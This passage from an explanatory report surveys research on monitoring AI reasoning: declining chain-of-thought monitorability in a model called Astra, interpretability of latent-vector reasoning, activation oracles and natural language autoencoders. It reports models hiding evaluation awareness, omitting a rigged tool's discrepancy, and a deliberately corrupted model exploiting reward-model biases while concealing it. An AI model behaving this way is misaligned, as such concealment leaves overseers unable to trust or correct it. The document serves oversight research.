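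Greenblatt welcomed the statement but pointed out that it was compatible with Astra having an adjustable depth that OpenAI had set low. An ordinary transformer's depth is fixed before training starts. Greenblatt wanted to know whether OpenAI could easily run Astra at much greater depth, perhaps after a little more training, and whether the design made it natural to add far more depth in the next model. After the release, Raschka wrote that Astra was highly likely to use looping, but that OpenAI had not officially confirmed it.

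Greenblatt also asked whether Astra was unusually good at reasoning without text. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has measured this ability, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the results. The institute gave models competition mathematics problems, allowed them no written reasoning, and estimated the length of problem, in minutes, that each model could solve half the time. The estimate was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and 30.9 minutes for Astra. The institute cautioned that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems had appeared in its training data.

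This is an 8.6-fold increase. If the relationship between layers and task length held here, a model would need to be about 2.3 times as deep as its predecessor to improve that much. Pachocki compared Astra's depth with GPT-4's, not Sol's, so outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from depth.

OpenAI also reran the monitorability evaluations that had shown little change during its earlier training runs, and this time the results were worse. At most lengths of reasoning, a monitor that read only the chain of thought could infer less about Astra's behaviour than about Sol's. Astra tended to write shorter and less informative reasoning, and sometimes almost none. Most of the gap closed when it wrote more. A monitor that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol.

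Astra could also control its reasoning text much better than earlier models. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. This weakens OpenAI's earlier reassurance that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought. Unlike in previous models, this control grew during Astra's reinforcement learning. This bears on the concern about outcome-based training, but the finding is about text and doesn't show that Astra's activations became harder to read.

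OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture did not cause the increase in control. It found that control rises with the ability to solve problems without writing. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after the system card, Pachocki (2026) concedes that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing" for three reasons. Models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise some of those messages. Models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning. Improved pretraining has also made them much more capable without any written reasoning. Pachocki hopes to combine text monitoring with activation monitoring.

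The last of these reasons doesn't fit the usual concern that reinforcement learning will make models opaque, because here pretraining on human text hides the reasoning.

Raschka also doubts that looping explains the loss, because more capable models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they need fewer words. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and Raschka doesn't think anyone considers Sol much less interpretable for that reason. This argument about the cause is reasonable, but a monitor still has less to read whether a model skips steps because of looping or because of skill. OpenAI says shorter reasoning is the main reason Astra is harder to monitor.

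*Astra is hard to monitor*, a September 2026 commentary, argues that greater capability explains much of the decline but not all of it. The author would have expected Astra's general ability to produce a figure of 5 to 9 minutes in the UK test. Other possible causes include recurrent depth, accidental training pressure on the chain of thought, and pretraining data that now contains many descriptions of how AI companies monitor their models. The commentary points out that OpenAI's explanation, greater capability, would be the worst one if true, because a company can abandon an architecture or fix a training mistake but is unlikely to give up capability.

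The episode also led to a direct disagreement about this report's title question. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon predicted that within a year, monitors based on interpretability would do at least as well as those that read chains of thought. Greenblatt replied that this might happen only because chains of thought had lost nearly all their value. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, wasn't very worried about a model twice as deep as GPT-4, but he rejected the idea that interpretability made readable reasoning unnecessary, calling the chain of thought "our best current tool for safety & interpretability".

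### Finding two numbers in six vectors

Small models that reason in vectors give some idea of what interpretability tools could recover if larger models stopped reasoning in text. *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* (Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, December 2025) applied the logit lens, linear probes and activation patching to a CODI version of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

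They first tested whether the vectors helped the model answer correctly. They trained a single model to answer directly, after written reasoning, or after six latent vectors. On school mathematics problems, it got 36.7% right when it answered directly, 42.1% with written reasoning and 41.6% with vectors. On common-sense questions, the vectors didn't help.

They then used problems like this one: a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and each current member then recruits 2 others. A person would work out 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens showed "8" at the third vector and "16" at the fifth. Most of the other readings made little sense. The pattern held across 1,000 problems, and the two intermediate values showed up strongly even when the model's final answer was wrong.

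Patching showed that the model used these values. The researchers replaced the third or fifth vector with an average taken from other problems. Accuracy didn't change when those problems had the same intermediate value, even though their wording and other numbers could differ, but it fell when they had a different value. The replacement also sometimes changed the answer in the way the researchers predicted. For example, if the replacement for the fifth vector stands for 10 instead of 16, the model should answer 8 + 10 = 18. The model gave the predicted answer far more often than when the researchers inserted a random vector, though still not very often.

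The model could work from the question itself as well as from the latent vectors. To separate the two sources, the researchers blurred the numbers in the question by averaging activations over 50 variants of it. The model then almost never answered correctly. When they restored the original latent vectors, accuracy recovered to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Vectors from other problems with the same intermediate values worked just as well. The two intermediate values seem to be most of what the vectors contribute. But the vectors hold only part of the calculation, so someone who read all six vectors correctly would still miss what the model does while it reads the question.

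### Recovering whole solutions

Cywinski and colleagues knew what to look for because every problem had exactly two intermediate steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested Coconut and CODI on a wider range of problems, using Llama 3.2 and GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters).

On two sets of logic puzzles, the models hardly needed their latent vectors. When the researchers shortened the latent reasoning or removed it entirely, the answers almost always stayed the same. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of their steps. In a fairer comparison, using one model that could answer with or without vectors, the vectors made a difference of at most 0.4 percentage points. Earlier researchers had argued that Coconut solves such puzzles by exploring several paths in parallel in its vectors. The model may do something like this while it reads the puzzle, but it doesn't need the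 vectors for it. Interpreting vectors that the model doesn't need would tell us little about how it reached its answer.

The models did need the vectors for mathematics. Dilgren and Wiegreffe took the logit lens's ten top-ranked tokens for each vector and searched them for a known correct solution. In one problem, someone spends 10 minutes on each of 3 crosswords and 5 minutes on each of 8 sudokus, and the total time is calculated in three steps, 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. They counted a solution as found if the result of every step appeared after the numbers used to calculate it.

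For the Coconut version of GPT-2, the search found a valid solution behind 65% of correct answers, or 93% if it could also take starting numbers from the question. For the other three models, it found one behind 65% to 71% of correct answers with the question's numbers, but only 8% to 17% without them. These models' vectors generally held the results of steps but not the numbers that produced them. Ten candidate tokens per vector could produce some matches by chance, so the researchers also searched for solutions to unrelated problems. They found at least one of five such solutions only 2% to 8% of the time.

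This method needs the correct solution in advance, which an overseer usually won't have. So Dilgren and Wiegreffe built a second method that proposes steps from the readings alone and then tests them. If a vector seems to hold 10 × 3 = 30, they change the 3 crosswords in the question to 5 and check whether the reading changes to 50. They ran three such tests on each step. Of the problems that the Coconut version of GPT-2 answered correctly, 93% had every step pass at least one test, and 67% had every step pass all three.

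Because these tests change the question rather than the vectors, they show that a vector tracks a quantity but not that the answer depends on it. The patching experiment shows this dependence for CODI, but only for problems with two intermediate steps.

For the same Coconut model, the method verified a full solution up to 62 percentage points less often when the answer was incorrect than when it was correct. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest treating the lack of a readable solution as a warning sign that the answer may be wrong. But overseers most need an explanation when something has gone wrong, and the method failed to find one most often in those cases.

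Model size had a mixed effect. With CODI, moving from GPT-2 to the larger Llama changed the share of verified solutions by no more than 8 percentage points, but with Coconut, the share fell by up to 49. Larger models may be harder to read, or the Coconut version of Llama may not have done much latent reasoning, since it got only 36% of the problems right, compared with 30% for a version that answered directly.

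### Monitoring without the text

An overseer may not need the whole solution to detect a particular behaviour. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, asked whether a monitor could detect when a model relied on a hint. They added a sentence such as "I think the answer is 1020" to a question. They counted a model as relying on the hint if it gave the suggested answer with the hint and a different answer without it. The monitor saw only the run with the hint.

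They compared four versions of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. One answered directly, one wrote out its reasoning, and two, CODI and SIM-CoT, used latent vectors. SIM-CoT is a variant of CODI whose training adds a decoder that reconstructs one written step from each vector. Because the models differed greatly in how much they used hints, the researchers trained all of them to use them.

The most reliable monitor overall was a probe on the activations at the answer. The table gives the probability that the probe scored a random case of hint use higher than a random case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For each kind of task, the researchers trained the probes on one dataset and tested them on another. The scores for the first dataset are calculated from the reported changes.

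| Model | Mathematics, familiar data | Mathematics, new data | General questions, familiar data | General questions, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written reasoning | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

In mathematics, the probe was almost as accurate without the text. On general questions, the probes for the latent models lost much more accuracy when the data changed, and the one for SIM-CoT fell almost to chance. A developer who had tested that probe only on familiar data would have expected it to work.

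The kind of task also mattered for monitors that read text. In mathematics, when a model with written reasoning relied on a hint, its answer contradicted its last calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% when it didn't rely on one. On general questions, where a model can find plausible support for many answers, the rates were 26% and 7%. Written reasoning gave a monitor little advantage on these questions.

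SIM-CoT trains a model to translate its own vectors into text, but its decoder didn't help the monitors. On math problems, the decoder's output often contained numbers from the calculation but was noisy and repetitive. On general questions, it turned every vector into a phrase beginning with "People".

The probe did well, but it read the activations at the answer, so it could detect that a hint had changed the answer without revealing anything about the reasoning that led to that answer. Researchers could label examples by running each question with and without the hint, but few kinds of misbehaviour are so easy to label. The models had also learned to rely on hints through special training, which may leave a clearer trace than a habit that develops on its own.

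None of these experiments covers recurrent depth, the design that The Information attributed to Astra. The evidence on that design is thinner and less encouraging. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), Lu and colleagues applied the logit lens and a related method to Huginn and found only limited evidence of step-by-step reasoning in arithmetic. What they could read depended heavily on the layer and the method. Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that the study searched for intermediate results, not complete solutions, and only in problems that the model had answered correctly. The study therefore can't settle whether Huginn reasons in a form the tools miss or does little step-by-step reasoning.

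### Why more reinforcement learning could mean less text

All the latent models that researchers read successfully had at most about one billion parameters, and the clearest results came from school mathematics, where intermediate results are numbers that often fit in a single token. The models had also learned from written solutions. Coconut's vectors replaced written steps one by one, and CODI's were trained to produce the same activations as written reasoning, so, as one would expect, the vectors contain the numbers a person would have written. The ROT-13 experiment has the same limitation, because its model learned the code from English text. Cywinski and colleagues expect that models trained purely by reinforcement learning, with no written examples, could develop more alien representations, which the logit lens would read less well.

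Reinforcement learning might also make such models more attractive to build. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* suggests that recurrent designs become more practical as developers spend more of their computing power on reinforcement learning and less on pretraining.

The reason is that the two kinds of training differ in how much a model can do at once. In pretraining, the text already exists, so an ordinary transformer can process all its tokens at the same time. For 1,000 tokens, the imaginary 50-layer model needs only 50 layers of computation in sequence. A model with a carried state has to finish each token before it starts the next, so it needs 50,000. This is a severe handicap, because AI chips are fast only when they do many calculations at once. In reinforcement learning, a model has to write an answer before anyone can reward it. Both designs write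 one token at a time, so both need 50,000 layers in sequence to produce 1,000 tokens. The ordinary transformer regains its advantage when the developer updates the weights, because by then the text exists. But the larger the share of the budget that goes into generating answers, the less a developer loses by choosing a carried state.

The argument explains less about Astra, because a looped model can process all the tokens of an existing text together and so never had this disadvantage in pretraining. The post raises the idea only as one possible reason why looped models are appearing now. But if the post is right about carried states, outcome-based training would add to opacity both by removing the pressure towards human-like reasoning and by making it cheaper to build models that don't need to write their reasoning down.

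The closest existing test of that combination is the Sokoban agent, which carried a hidden state from move to move and learned from rewards alone. Researchers could still read its plans, but they had a small board to compare the plans with, which they would not have with a language model.

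## Translating activations into language

The most ambitious proposal for keeping pace is to train a language model to describe a system's activations in whole sentences. Nobody would have to label examples of every concept, and developers could repeat the training whenever the system changed. But the translator starts as a copy of a model that uses human language, and a system trained only on results might drift away from that language.

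### Asking questions about activations

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, trained a copy of a language model, which they called a decoder, to answer questions about the original model's activations. Their method, which first circulated in 2024, had four steps:

1. They put an instruction such as "Imagine you are a pirate" in front of an ordinary question such as "What color is the sky?", so that the original model would answer in a recognizable way.
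2. They recorded the original model's activations as it read this text.
3. They had an OpenAI model write questions and answers about the behaviour, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate".
4. They gave the decoder the activations and the question, and trained it to produce the answer.

A decoder that always received the activations at the word "pirate" could read the word directly from them. So for some of the 16,732 examples, the researchers gave it only the activations from the question about the sky, where attention had carried traces of the instruction.

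To test the decoder, they secretly told the original model to play a famous person. The decoder, given only activations on the user's messages, identified the person more often than GPT-4 did from the full text of the conversation. Its lead was 2.7 percentage points on a mixed list of people and 18.7 points on a list of scientists, who are harder to tell apart. An earlier method, which inserted activations into a copy of the model without training the copy to read them, scored at least 76 points lower than the decoder.

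In December 2025, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a much wider range of questions. The prompt for an activation oracle gives the layer that the activations came from, then a question mark as a placeholder for each activation, then the question. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds each activation v to the oracle's own vector h at the matching placeholder:

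new h = h + (length of h) × v ÷ (length of v)

If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. An activation of (0, 20) is then scaled to (0, 5) and added to h, giving (3, 9). Every activation is scaled to the length of h in this way, whatever its original length, and the oracle's later layers process the result as if it were part of the text.

The oracles learned from about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions from LatentQA, and others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review was positive, adapted from seven existing datasets. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that the rest were about 600,000 exercises in predicting the words just before or after an activation. These exercises need no human labels because the text contains the answers.

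### The secret-word test

Other researchers had fine-tuned 20 copies of Google's Gemma-2-9B to play Taboo. Each copy gave hints about a secret word but never wrote it. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle on the original Gemma only, then gave it activations from the 20 copies and asked for the word. It was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The word appeared nowhere in the text, so the oracle can't have copied it from there.

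More varied training helped. Ten of the 12 combinations of model and test gave their best results with all three kinds of data. Most scores also rose when the researchers kept the total at 400,000 examples but replaced some of the labelled questions with word prediction, so variety helped even without more data. Increasing the total to a million examples raised them further. Scores were still low on some tests. In one, the researchers taught models facts about 100 fictional people, and the oracle had to recover a person's favourite food or sport from activations on the name. Open models averaged about 5% with an untrained reader and 14% with the fully trained oracle.

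The oracles were harder to trust outside the game. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes answers that were too vague to be wrong, and confident but made-up details when the researchers pressed for specifics. It also attributes many apparent successes to text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the words near an activation and bases its answer on them, so an overseer who already has the transcript learns nothing new.

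An oracle can also make inferences that the target model never made. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has registered several clues about a user without inferring that the user is Irish. An oracle might combine the clues and report that the model believes the user is Irish.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to make text inversion less rewarding. They had Claude split a model's chain of thought in two and write questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the text of the first. This was the largest of several improvements that together raised a chance-adjusted benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.435. The oracles still hallucinated often, but repeated sampling made the errors easier to spot. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers took ten samples and kept an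 answer only if at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the kept answers were right, but they kept answers for only 19.4% of cases.

### How a natural language autoencoder learns

Apart from the word-prediction exercises, an oracle's training questions need known answers, and nobody may know any for a system with unfamiliar concepts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published in May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic describe a method that needs no questions. They trained two copies of the target model together. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, contains only the layers up to the one under study and is trained to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

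Copies of the model can't do this without preparation, and in early attempts the verbalizer wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on example descriptions. To make these, they cut off passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model must be "thinking about" at the last word. Claude based these lists on the text alone, so they were guesses. The verbalizer learned to produce the lists from the activations at that word, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the lists.

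Reinforcement learning then improves the verbalizer. Its reward for a description is

reward = −(distance between the original and rebuilt activations)²

For the open models, the researchers used the same group-based method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. Suppose the activation is (3, 1), and the verbalizer samples two descriptions, from which the reconstructor produces (2, 1) and (1, 1). The rewards are −1 and −4, which average −2.5, so training makes the first description more likely and the second less likely. At the same time, supervised training adjusts the reconstructor to rebuild activations more accurately from the descriptions.

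The reward depends only on how close the rebuilt vector is to the original, so a false or unreadable description gets the same reward as a true one if it leads to the same rebuilt vector. This is outcome-based reinforcement learning, with the description serving as the chain of thought. Sullivan and Koller argue that such rewards leave wording free to drift, and their argument therefore applies to the translator as well. Some early runs without the warm start degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. To keep the text readable, the researchers rely on the warm start and on a penalty for moving too far from the style learned during it.

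To measure how much a description leaves out, researchers compare the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

fraction of variance unexplained = total squared error ÷ total squared distance from the average

If four activations are the single numbers 1, 3, 5 and 7, their average is 4, and their squared distances from that average add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20.

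| Method | Rebuilt values | Total squared error | Fraction unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly accurate reconstruction | 2, 2, 6, 6 | 4 | 4/20 = 0.2 |
| Guessing the average | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 20 | 20/20 = 1 |
| First reconstruction plus 3 | 5, 5, 9, 9 | 40 | 40/20 = 2 |

The 5, 5, 9, 9 reconstruction separates small values from large ones as well as 2, 2, 6, 6 does, but its values are all 3 higher, which makes it worse than guessing the average. A description can therefore score above 1 and still contain information.

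For Claude models, the warm start left 60% to 70% of the variance unexplained, and reinforcement learning reduced this to between 20% and 40%. Training takes a lot of compute. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, lowering the unexplained share from 62% to 29% took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

### Findings on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one transcript, the descriptions referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, the first obvious cue. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

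In another case, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool that the researchers had rigged to return the wrong answer, 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that result. A separate method, which traces how features influence an output, supported this account.

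The researchers also edited descriptions to test the effect. Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two rebuilt vectors to the model's activation. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd. In a second experiment, the researchers told the model in a system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number. After they changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often. They caution that the model's original behaviour was sensitive to small changes in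 the setup.

The most important use was detecting whether the model suspected it was being tested without saying so. The researchers produced descriptions at 50 random points in each response and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned an evaluation. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), this flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never voiced suspicion in them. It flagged 26% of problems on a popular coding benchmark and under 1% of real conversations.

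One description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript, so even rare false alarms add up. If each description had an independent 0.6% chance of a false alarm, 26% of transcripts would be flagged by mistake. The results from real conversations are evidence against a false-alarm rate that high in general, though test prompts might set off more false alarms than ordinary prompts do.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, and the measure fell or stayed the same. When they steered the model towards or away from awareness of being tested, the measure moved in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that an activation that encodes only whether a prompt looks artificial would respond in the same way. The experiments show that the descriptions track some difference between tests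 and real use, but not that the model believes it is being tested.

### Uncovering a hidden motive

In an auditing test, investigators must find out what is wrong with a model that researchers have deliberately corrupted. Anthropic's target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the target to exploit most of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate into recipes, and to hide this. The investigator, another Claude model, succeeded if it established that the target had learned of the biases as a documented phenomenon.

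Investigators without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders found individual quirks, such as a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output sometimes described the quirks as known reward-model biases, and on some prompts it mentioned the Oxford study. The autoencoder's own training did not include the fictional documents, but its two halves started as copies of the corrupted model, so their weights already contained the knowledge.

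An auditor would normally have that advantage too, since a developer can copy its own model. But an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to read. The researchers chose one just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained the autoencoder on a layer two thirds of the way through the network, as they did for their other experiments, the descriptions mentioned particular biases but not the concept of reward-model bias. Investigators who could search the documents from the first stage of training also did well without the autoencoder.

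### Whether the descriptions are true

Training might have led the verbalizer and reconstructor to use a code in which, for example, the order of the bullet points carries meaning. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the points, paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French, then ran the reconstructor on the altered text. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, and the drop in quality didn't grow during training, so a code based on exact wording or order is unlikely.

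Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can rule out every code. For example, a verbalizer could write "penalty" for "reward" and "reward" for "penalty", and the reconstructor could swap the words back before doing anything else. The reconstructed activations and every score would stay the same, but a person reading the text would believe the opposite of the truth. If the swap also covered synonyms and translations, paraphrasing wouldn't expose it. The warm start makes such a complete reversal improbable.

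Ordinary errors are a bigger problem in practice. The descriptions often contained false claims about the text the model was reading, and these didn't become rarer with training. Broad themes were more reliable than details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description gave the correct subject but named a source the passage never mentioned. Claims that recurred in the descriptions for several neighbouring words were also more often true. On average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

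Šekrst and Geld suggest why the errors persist. Suppose a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right vector from the part about the words, so the part about the model's decision could be false without making the reconstruction worse. In their terms, reconstruction rewards a text for identifying an activation, whether or not the text explains it. Claims about the model's reasoning are the reason to use the tool, but they are harder to verify than claims about the input, which people can check against the transcript.

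Denamganaï tested this distinction on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, with about 95 real conversations each. A language model judge had to pick the true account of a conversation over several fluent alternatives with one or two false claims. Its score was scaled so that 0% matched its performance when the evidence was shuffled between conversations, and 100% was a perfect ranking. The judge scored 92% to 100% with the transcript, but with the autoencoder's description it scored only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. It scored 19% with an activation oracle's answer and at most 7% with the logit lens. Yet other monitors scored 58% to 74% when they only had to match a description of a Qwen activation to its conversation.

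The verbalizer does more than guess from familiar phrases, however. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave it combinations of activations that no model had produced, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". Depending on the model, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the word that completed the analogy, in this case "queen", and they almost never named the subtracted word. Because an added word such as "woman" might remind the verbalizer of the answer, the researchers also looked only at cases where the description of that word alone never mentioned the answer. In those cases, the descriptions of the combinations still named it 77% to 82% of the time.

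### An internal chain of thought

If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, an overseer would like to read a step-by-step account of it from the activations. A 2026 follow-up tested whether the autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models could provide one. It used Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models had to answer about 900 competition problems without writing anything first, and the researchers examined the activation at the last token before the answer.

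Qwen's autoencoder scored above 1 on the fraction of variance unexplained, which means its reconstructions from the descriptions were less accurate than always guessing the average direction of that layer's activations on such problems. The problems' difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because on 39 easier problems that Qwen had answered correctly, only 10 of the reconstructions beat the average direction.

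Much of the error was a constant offset, like the extra 3 in the example with 5, 5, 9, 9. After the researchers corrected for it, more than three quarters of the reconstructions beat the average, so the descriptions contained some information about which problem Qwen was solving. But when the researchers changed only the key number in a problem, the reconstructions hardly reflected the change, and a description that loses the numbers can't usefully explain a calculation.

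The descriptions for Gemma and Llama were better, and occasionally impressive. Asked for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), Gemma answered 2, and the description included the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer. But few descriptions gave coherent reasoning, and a verbalizer that had inferred the problem and the answer could have filled in plausible steps without reading them from the activations. The activation oracle for another Qwen model sometimes seemed to do this. Given the activations from the problem's text, it wrote out a solution even when the model's own answer was completely wrong.

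Another problem shows why the intervention test needs controls. Gemma had to find the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite (divisible by a number other than 1 and themselves). The correct answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, which are composite numbers that pass certain tests for primes, and 561 is the smallest of them. The researchers edited this mistake out of the description and steered Gemma with the difference, and it corrected its answer. Across 65 promising cases, this kind of edit corrected 11 answers, while a steering vector from a random other problem corrected 10. A corrected answer is therefore not strong evidence that the description had found the cause of the error, because disturbing the activation was often enough to change the answer, regardless of the edit's content.

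These models may also have done little reasoning for an autoencoder to find. Gemma solved 15% of the problems and Llama 18%, so many of their answers may have been guesses. The results don't show what a better autoencoder could find in a model that reliably solves such problems without writing out its reasoning.

### When the target changes

Natural language autoencoders still work quite well after the target model is lightly retrained. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which autoencoders trained on the original models were applied to twelve versions fine-tuned to hide a secret word. The descriptions named the model's own secret word at 14% to 27% of positions in the text, and another model's at no more than 2.8%. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that an autoencoder could be reused on lightly fine-tuned copies of its target,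 with a noticeable loss only for the largest of four models. The fine-tuning was narrow, and most of the models still used language and reasoned much as before.

The closest thing to a test of the method on heavy reinforcement learning comes from Anthropic's own models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually build their autoencoders from a version of Claude that has had little or no reinforcement learning. They report that the autoencoders transfer well between versions, but say they didn't study this carefully. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 explained less variance than those for two smaller Claude models, but did best on four of five tests of how informative the descriptions were. So the method can produce useful text about a fully trained commercial model. The effect of reinforcement learning on readability can't be isolated from this comparison, because the models also differed in size,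 training data and the effort spent on each autoencoder.

The method would have a different problem if the target model's language had drifted from human language. If the model had come to write "marinade" for "carry the one", a verbalizer copied from it might use "marinade" in the same sense, and a reconstructor copied from it would decode the word correctly. The explanation would then score well without helping a human reader. A warm start would train both copies to use ordinary English again, but it depends on another model summarizing the target's text, which is difficult if that model can't interpret the text.

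Developers could instead use a separate model as the translator. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which presents a method for reducing hallucinations, offers some support for this. It reports that a reader with 4 billion parameters decoded activations from larger models better than readers matched to those models did. A separate translator would still write in English if the target's own language drifted, but it would have to learn what the unfamiliar activations mean.

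Some concepts may not fit into a short text in any language. Researchers could partly teach AlphaZero's chess concepts through examples but struggled to put them into words. A verbalizer could in principle convey the nameless quantity in the pump network by listing a few pumps for which it is high. But if the penalty for unusual text is weak, a private code that the reconstructor can decode may get a higher reward than a clumsy explanation. If the penalty is strong, leaving the quantity out may work better than trying to explain it. For a quantity that accounts for 1% of the variance in the activations, omitting it would raise the unexplained fraction by only 0.01.

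Even when English has the words, the descriptions may leave out what an overseer needs. Denamganaï ran the same kind of test as Ferreira and colleagues, asking whether a hint in a multiple-choice question had caused a model's answer. A linear probe could again detect this from the activations, but the autoencoder's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of the information. English can easily express that a model followed a hint, so the limit was in the tool rather than the language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model can't put some of its own information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into it. A copy of the model might also be unable to describe that information, though a probe might still detect it.

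Bauer and colleagues expect oracles to be especially valuable for models that reason in vectors, where there is no text to read. iter.ca's *Latent reasoning oracles research notes* describe an early attempt, an oracle for a one-billion-parameter CODI model whose answers were "mostly coherent but wrong". When asked what the model was thinking about, the oracle tended to give the final answer to the problem, such as 72. Information about the steps was probably available, since Cywinski and colleagues had found intermediate results in a similar model with the logit lens. The notes attribute the failure to the training exercises, all of which involved the final answer. Better exercises are hard to make because writing a correct question and answer about a latent step requires already knowing what the step means.

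A natural language autoencoder wouldn't need those answers, since it can check its descriptions against the vectors. It would still need a warm start, with a first set of descriptions to train on. Developers could take these from the written solutions that a CODI model learned from, but a model that had learned through rewards alone to reason in vectors would have no such solutions.

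## Whether a network's own parts are legible

Researchers can read a network's own parts, chiefly the neurons in its multilayer perceptrons, instead of translating its activations into language. Reinforcement learning could make these parts harder to read if they are readable only because the network learned from human data, but they might stay readable if networks develop readable parts whatever they learn from.

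Most researchers gave up interpreting individual neurons because they believed each neuron represents unrelated concepts. In October 2026, a researcher who had helped establish that belief withdrew it.

### Three features in two numbers

The belief rests on the superposition hypothesis. Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to record whether a picture contains a dog, a cat or a car. With one number per concept, it could record only two of them. But it can instead give each concept a direction, 120 degrees from the others:

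dog = (1, 0), cat = (−0.5, 0.87), car = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation is the sum of the directions for the concepts in the picture. To detect a concept, a later layer takes the dot product of the activation and that concept's direction, then sets negative results to zero.

| Picture contains | Activation | Results for dog, cat, car | With negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
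| Dog and cat | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network reads a concept perfectly when it appears alone. When two appear together, it reads each at half strength, and it can't distinguish all three from none. This error is called interference, and how often it happens depends on how often concepts occur together. If each concept appears independently in 1% of pictures, two or more coincide in only about 0.03%, so the network gains a third concept with very little error. If each appears independently in half the pictures, two or more coincide in half of them.

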